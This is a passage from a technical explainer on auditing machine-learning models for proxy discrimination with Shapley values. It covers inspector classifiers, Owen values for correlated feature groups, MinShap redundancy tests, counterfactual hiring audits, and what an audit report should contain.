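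The marginal value of mileage in the insurer's model would be based on the full 7 and could not show this split. The regression test needs data on actual claims and a reasonable regression model, and it becomes unreliable when the feature and the attribute are nearly identical.

### When the attribute is not an input

Many organisations do not give their models sex or ethnicity. The marginal value of the attribute is then zero by definition. An auditor who knows the attribute for a sample of people can add it as an extra player and calculate conditional, causal and asymmetric values, as in the bicycle example. The added attribute takes some credit from the other features, so the auditor should also report their values without it.

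A protected attribute can have a Shapley value of zero even when a model's outputs differ between groups. *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (2025) considers demographic parity, which requires a model's outputs to have the same distribution in every group. For a linear model with independent features, parity holds if and only if the protected attribute's Shapley values are all zero. This result does not extend to dependent features. In the bicycle model, for example, sex has a marginal Shapley value of zero, but men receive larger frames on average.

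*Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (Ferrara, 2026) describes a way to use Shapley values without making the protected attribute a player. The auditor calculates the Shapley values of the model's inputs for many people, then trains a second classifier, the "inspector", to predict each person's group from those Shapley values. If the inspector does better than chance, the model's explanations differ between groups.

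The inspector can detect effects that cancel out in the predictions. Suppose the model is P1 − P2, and both features are on average 1 unit higher for men. The average prediction is the same for both sexes, but P1 tends to raise men's predictions and P2 tends to lower them, and the inspector can learn this pattern.

Ferrara takes the inspector's success as proof that a model treats groups differently. That is true in a very broad sense, which would also cover the bicycle model. In that model, the marginal value of height is a third of the customer's deviation from average height, so an inspector could use it to predict sex well above chance. The test shows that a model uses features that predict the group, but not that it uses them improperly.

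CONDOR, another method in Ferrara's thesis, does separate legitimate features from the rest. It removes the parts of the model's ranking and the protected attribute that the legitimate features can predict, then tests whether the remainders are still related. Like the admissions test, it requires someone to say which features are legitimate.

### Scoring correlated features as a group

Since the data don't determine how to divide credit among interchangeable proxies, reporting a total for the whole group is safer. The simplest way is to treat the group as a single player. The Owen value gives each group a total and divides it among the members by averaging only over orders in which each group's members enter consecutively. *Dimensions of Power* (2026) recommends the Owen value when several signals belong to the same body of evidence.

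Grouping features can change their total attributions considerably. Suppose postcode, school district and income all carry identical information, and there are 12 units of attribution to divide among them. Under the conditional rule, the first feature to enter an ordering gets all 12.

| Groups | Postcode | School district | Income |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Postcode with school district | 3 | 3 | 6 |
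| School district with income | 6 | 3 | 3 |

Without groups, the two neighbourhood features get 8 of the 12 units, although together they carry no more information than income does. Grouping them reduces their total to 6. Grouping school district with income, instead of with the other neighbourhood feature, raises the neighbourhood total to 9.

Zhou, Xiao and Weng (2026), in *Owen-based Semantics and Hierarchy-Aware Explanation (O-Shap)*, warn that the usefulness of Owen values depends critically on how one defines the groups. They are mainly concerned with images, where the groups are regions of pixels, but the table shows that the choice matters just as much for an audit. The auditor should therefore choose the groups before seeing any attributions. The formula's symmetry still produces the equal split within a group, so the split is not evidence about which member matters more.

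### Testing whether a proxy is redundant

If a proxy adds no information about the outcome beyond what the legitimate features carry, the organisation can drop it with little loss of accuracy. Ordinary Shapley values cannot identify such proxies, because they also credit a feature for information that other features carry. *MinShap* (Zheng and Raskutti, 2026) replaces the average contribution over feature orders with the minimum, and counts a feature as redundant if that minimum is zero. Its v(S) measures how well a model can predict the outcome from the features in S alone.

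In their example, X1 affects X2, X2 affects X3, and X3 affects the outcome. X1 has variance 1, and each later variable equals the one before it plus independent noise with variance 1. A feature's contribution is how much it reduces the variance of the prediction error.

| Feature | Contribution in each of the six orders | Average | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| X1 | 1, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0.33 | 0 |
| X2 | 1, 0, 2, 2, 0, 0 | 0.83 | 0 |
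| X3 | 1, 2, 1, 1, 3, 3 | 1.83 | 1 |

All three features have positive Shapley values, but only X3 has a positive minimum. Once X3 is known, the other two add nothing.

The method assumes that a feature that adds nothing to one set of features will also add nothing to any larger set. Zheng and Raskutti show that this holds if the outcome causes none of the features and the statistical dependences in the data match the causal graph. The assumption fails for the XOR function, where both inputs would have a minimum of zero even though the prediction needs both, and in the diabetes example, where the size of a patient's breakfast helps only once the doctor knows the glucose reading.

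When two proxies are identical, neither adds anything once the other is included, so MinShap would classify both as redundant. A lender that removed both would lose all the information they carry. The lender should remove one feature at a time and repeat the test, or test the pair as a unit.

In simulations with 20 features and 3,000 cases, MinShap selected the relevant features more accurately than three established methods. With small samples, two of those methods did better because MinShap missed too many relevant features. Results on California house prices suggest a similar problem. With random forests, MinShap usually kept only three of the eight features, and the prediction error was about 9 percent higher than with the seven features one of the other methods kept. Some of the features MinShap left out were evidently useful, so a proxy that fails the test is not necessarily redundant.

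### Recent audits in hiring and medicine

A large attribution to a proxy does not always mean that the proxy changed the decision. A strong applicant may lose many points because of a proxy and still get an interview, while a borderline applicant may lose a single point and be rejected. *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (2026) therefore divides the features into protected proxies and legitimate qualifications, then changes the proxies and checks how each decision responds. In its evaluation, attribution size alone did not identify the decisions that bias had changed. This is a good reason to report changed decisions alongside Shapley values, although the method depends on how the features are first divided.

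*Auditing Path-Specific Fairness Across Causal Discovery Algorithms* (2026) examines whether an auditor can learn the causal graph from data. Using a heart-failure dataset, it separates a sensitive attribute's direct effect, its indirect effect through other features, and the spurious association from common causes. Part of the association counted as indirect under some algorithms and spurious under others, and a ratio of fairness to usefulness changed sign relative to the reference graph.

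An auditor who relied on one algorithm could therefore report that an attribute affects the output through other features when the attribute and those features merely share a cause. The rival-graph procedure described earlier is especially important here, because changing a single arrow could reverse the audit's conclusion.

### What an audit should report

An audit's results can also vary for reasons unrelated to the causal assumptions. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (2026) identifies three sources of random variation: the sample of coalitions, the background rows that fill in unknown features, and the training of the model. A report on possible proxies should include:

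- **The question.** State which of the four questions the audit addresses, and the formula for v(S). The word "interventional" is not enough.
- **The model and the players.** Identify the exact version of the model, list every feature in the game, and say whether the sensitive attribute is an input or an extra player.
- **The estimates.** Name the background data or the method for estimating conditional distributions. For conditional values, include the error-check score and the results from a second estimator.
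- **The causal assumptions.** Give the order or graph, the label for each unordered group, the person or evidence behind each assumption, and the results under plausible alternatives.
- **The resolving variables.** Say who approved each one and why, and show how the sensitive attribute's value changes without that approval.
- **The groups.** Report a total for each set of closely correlated features, explain how the auditor chose the sets, and mark any split within a set as a convention.
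- **The people affected.** Show the distribution of individual values for each demographic group, and the number of decisions that change when the proxies change.
- **The variation.** Repeat the calculation with new coalition samples and background rows. Retrain the model several times if the conclusion is about the training procedure, and repeat the audit whenever a new version goes into use.
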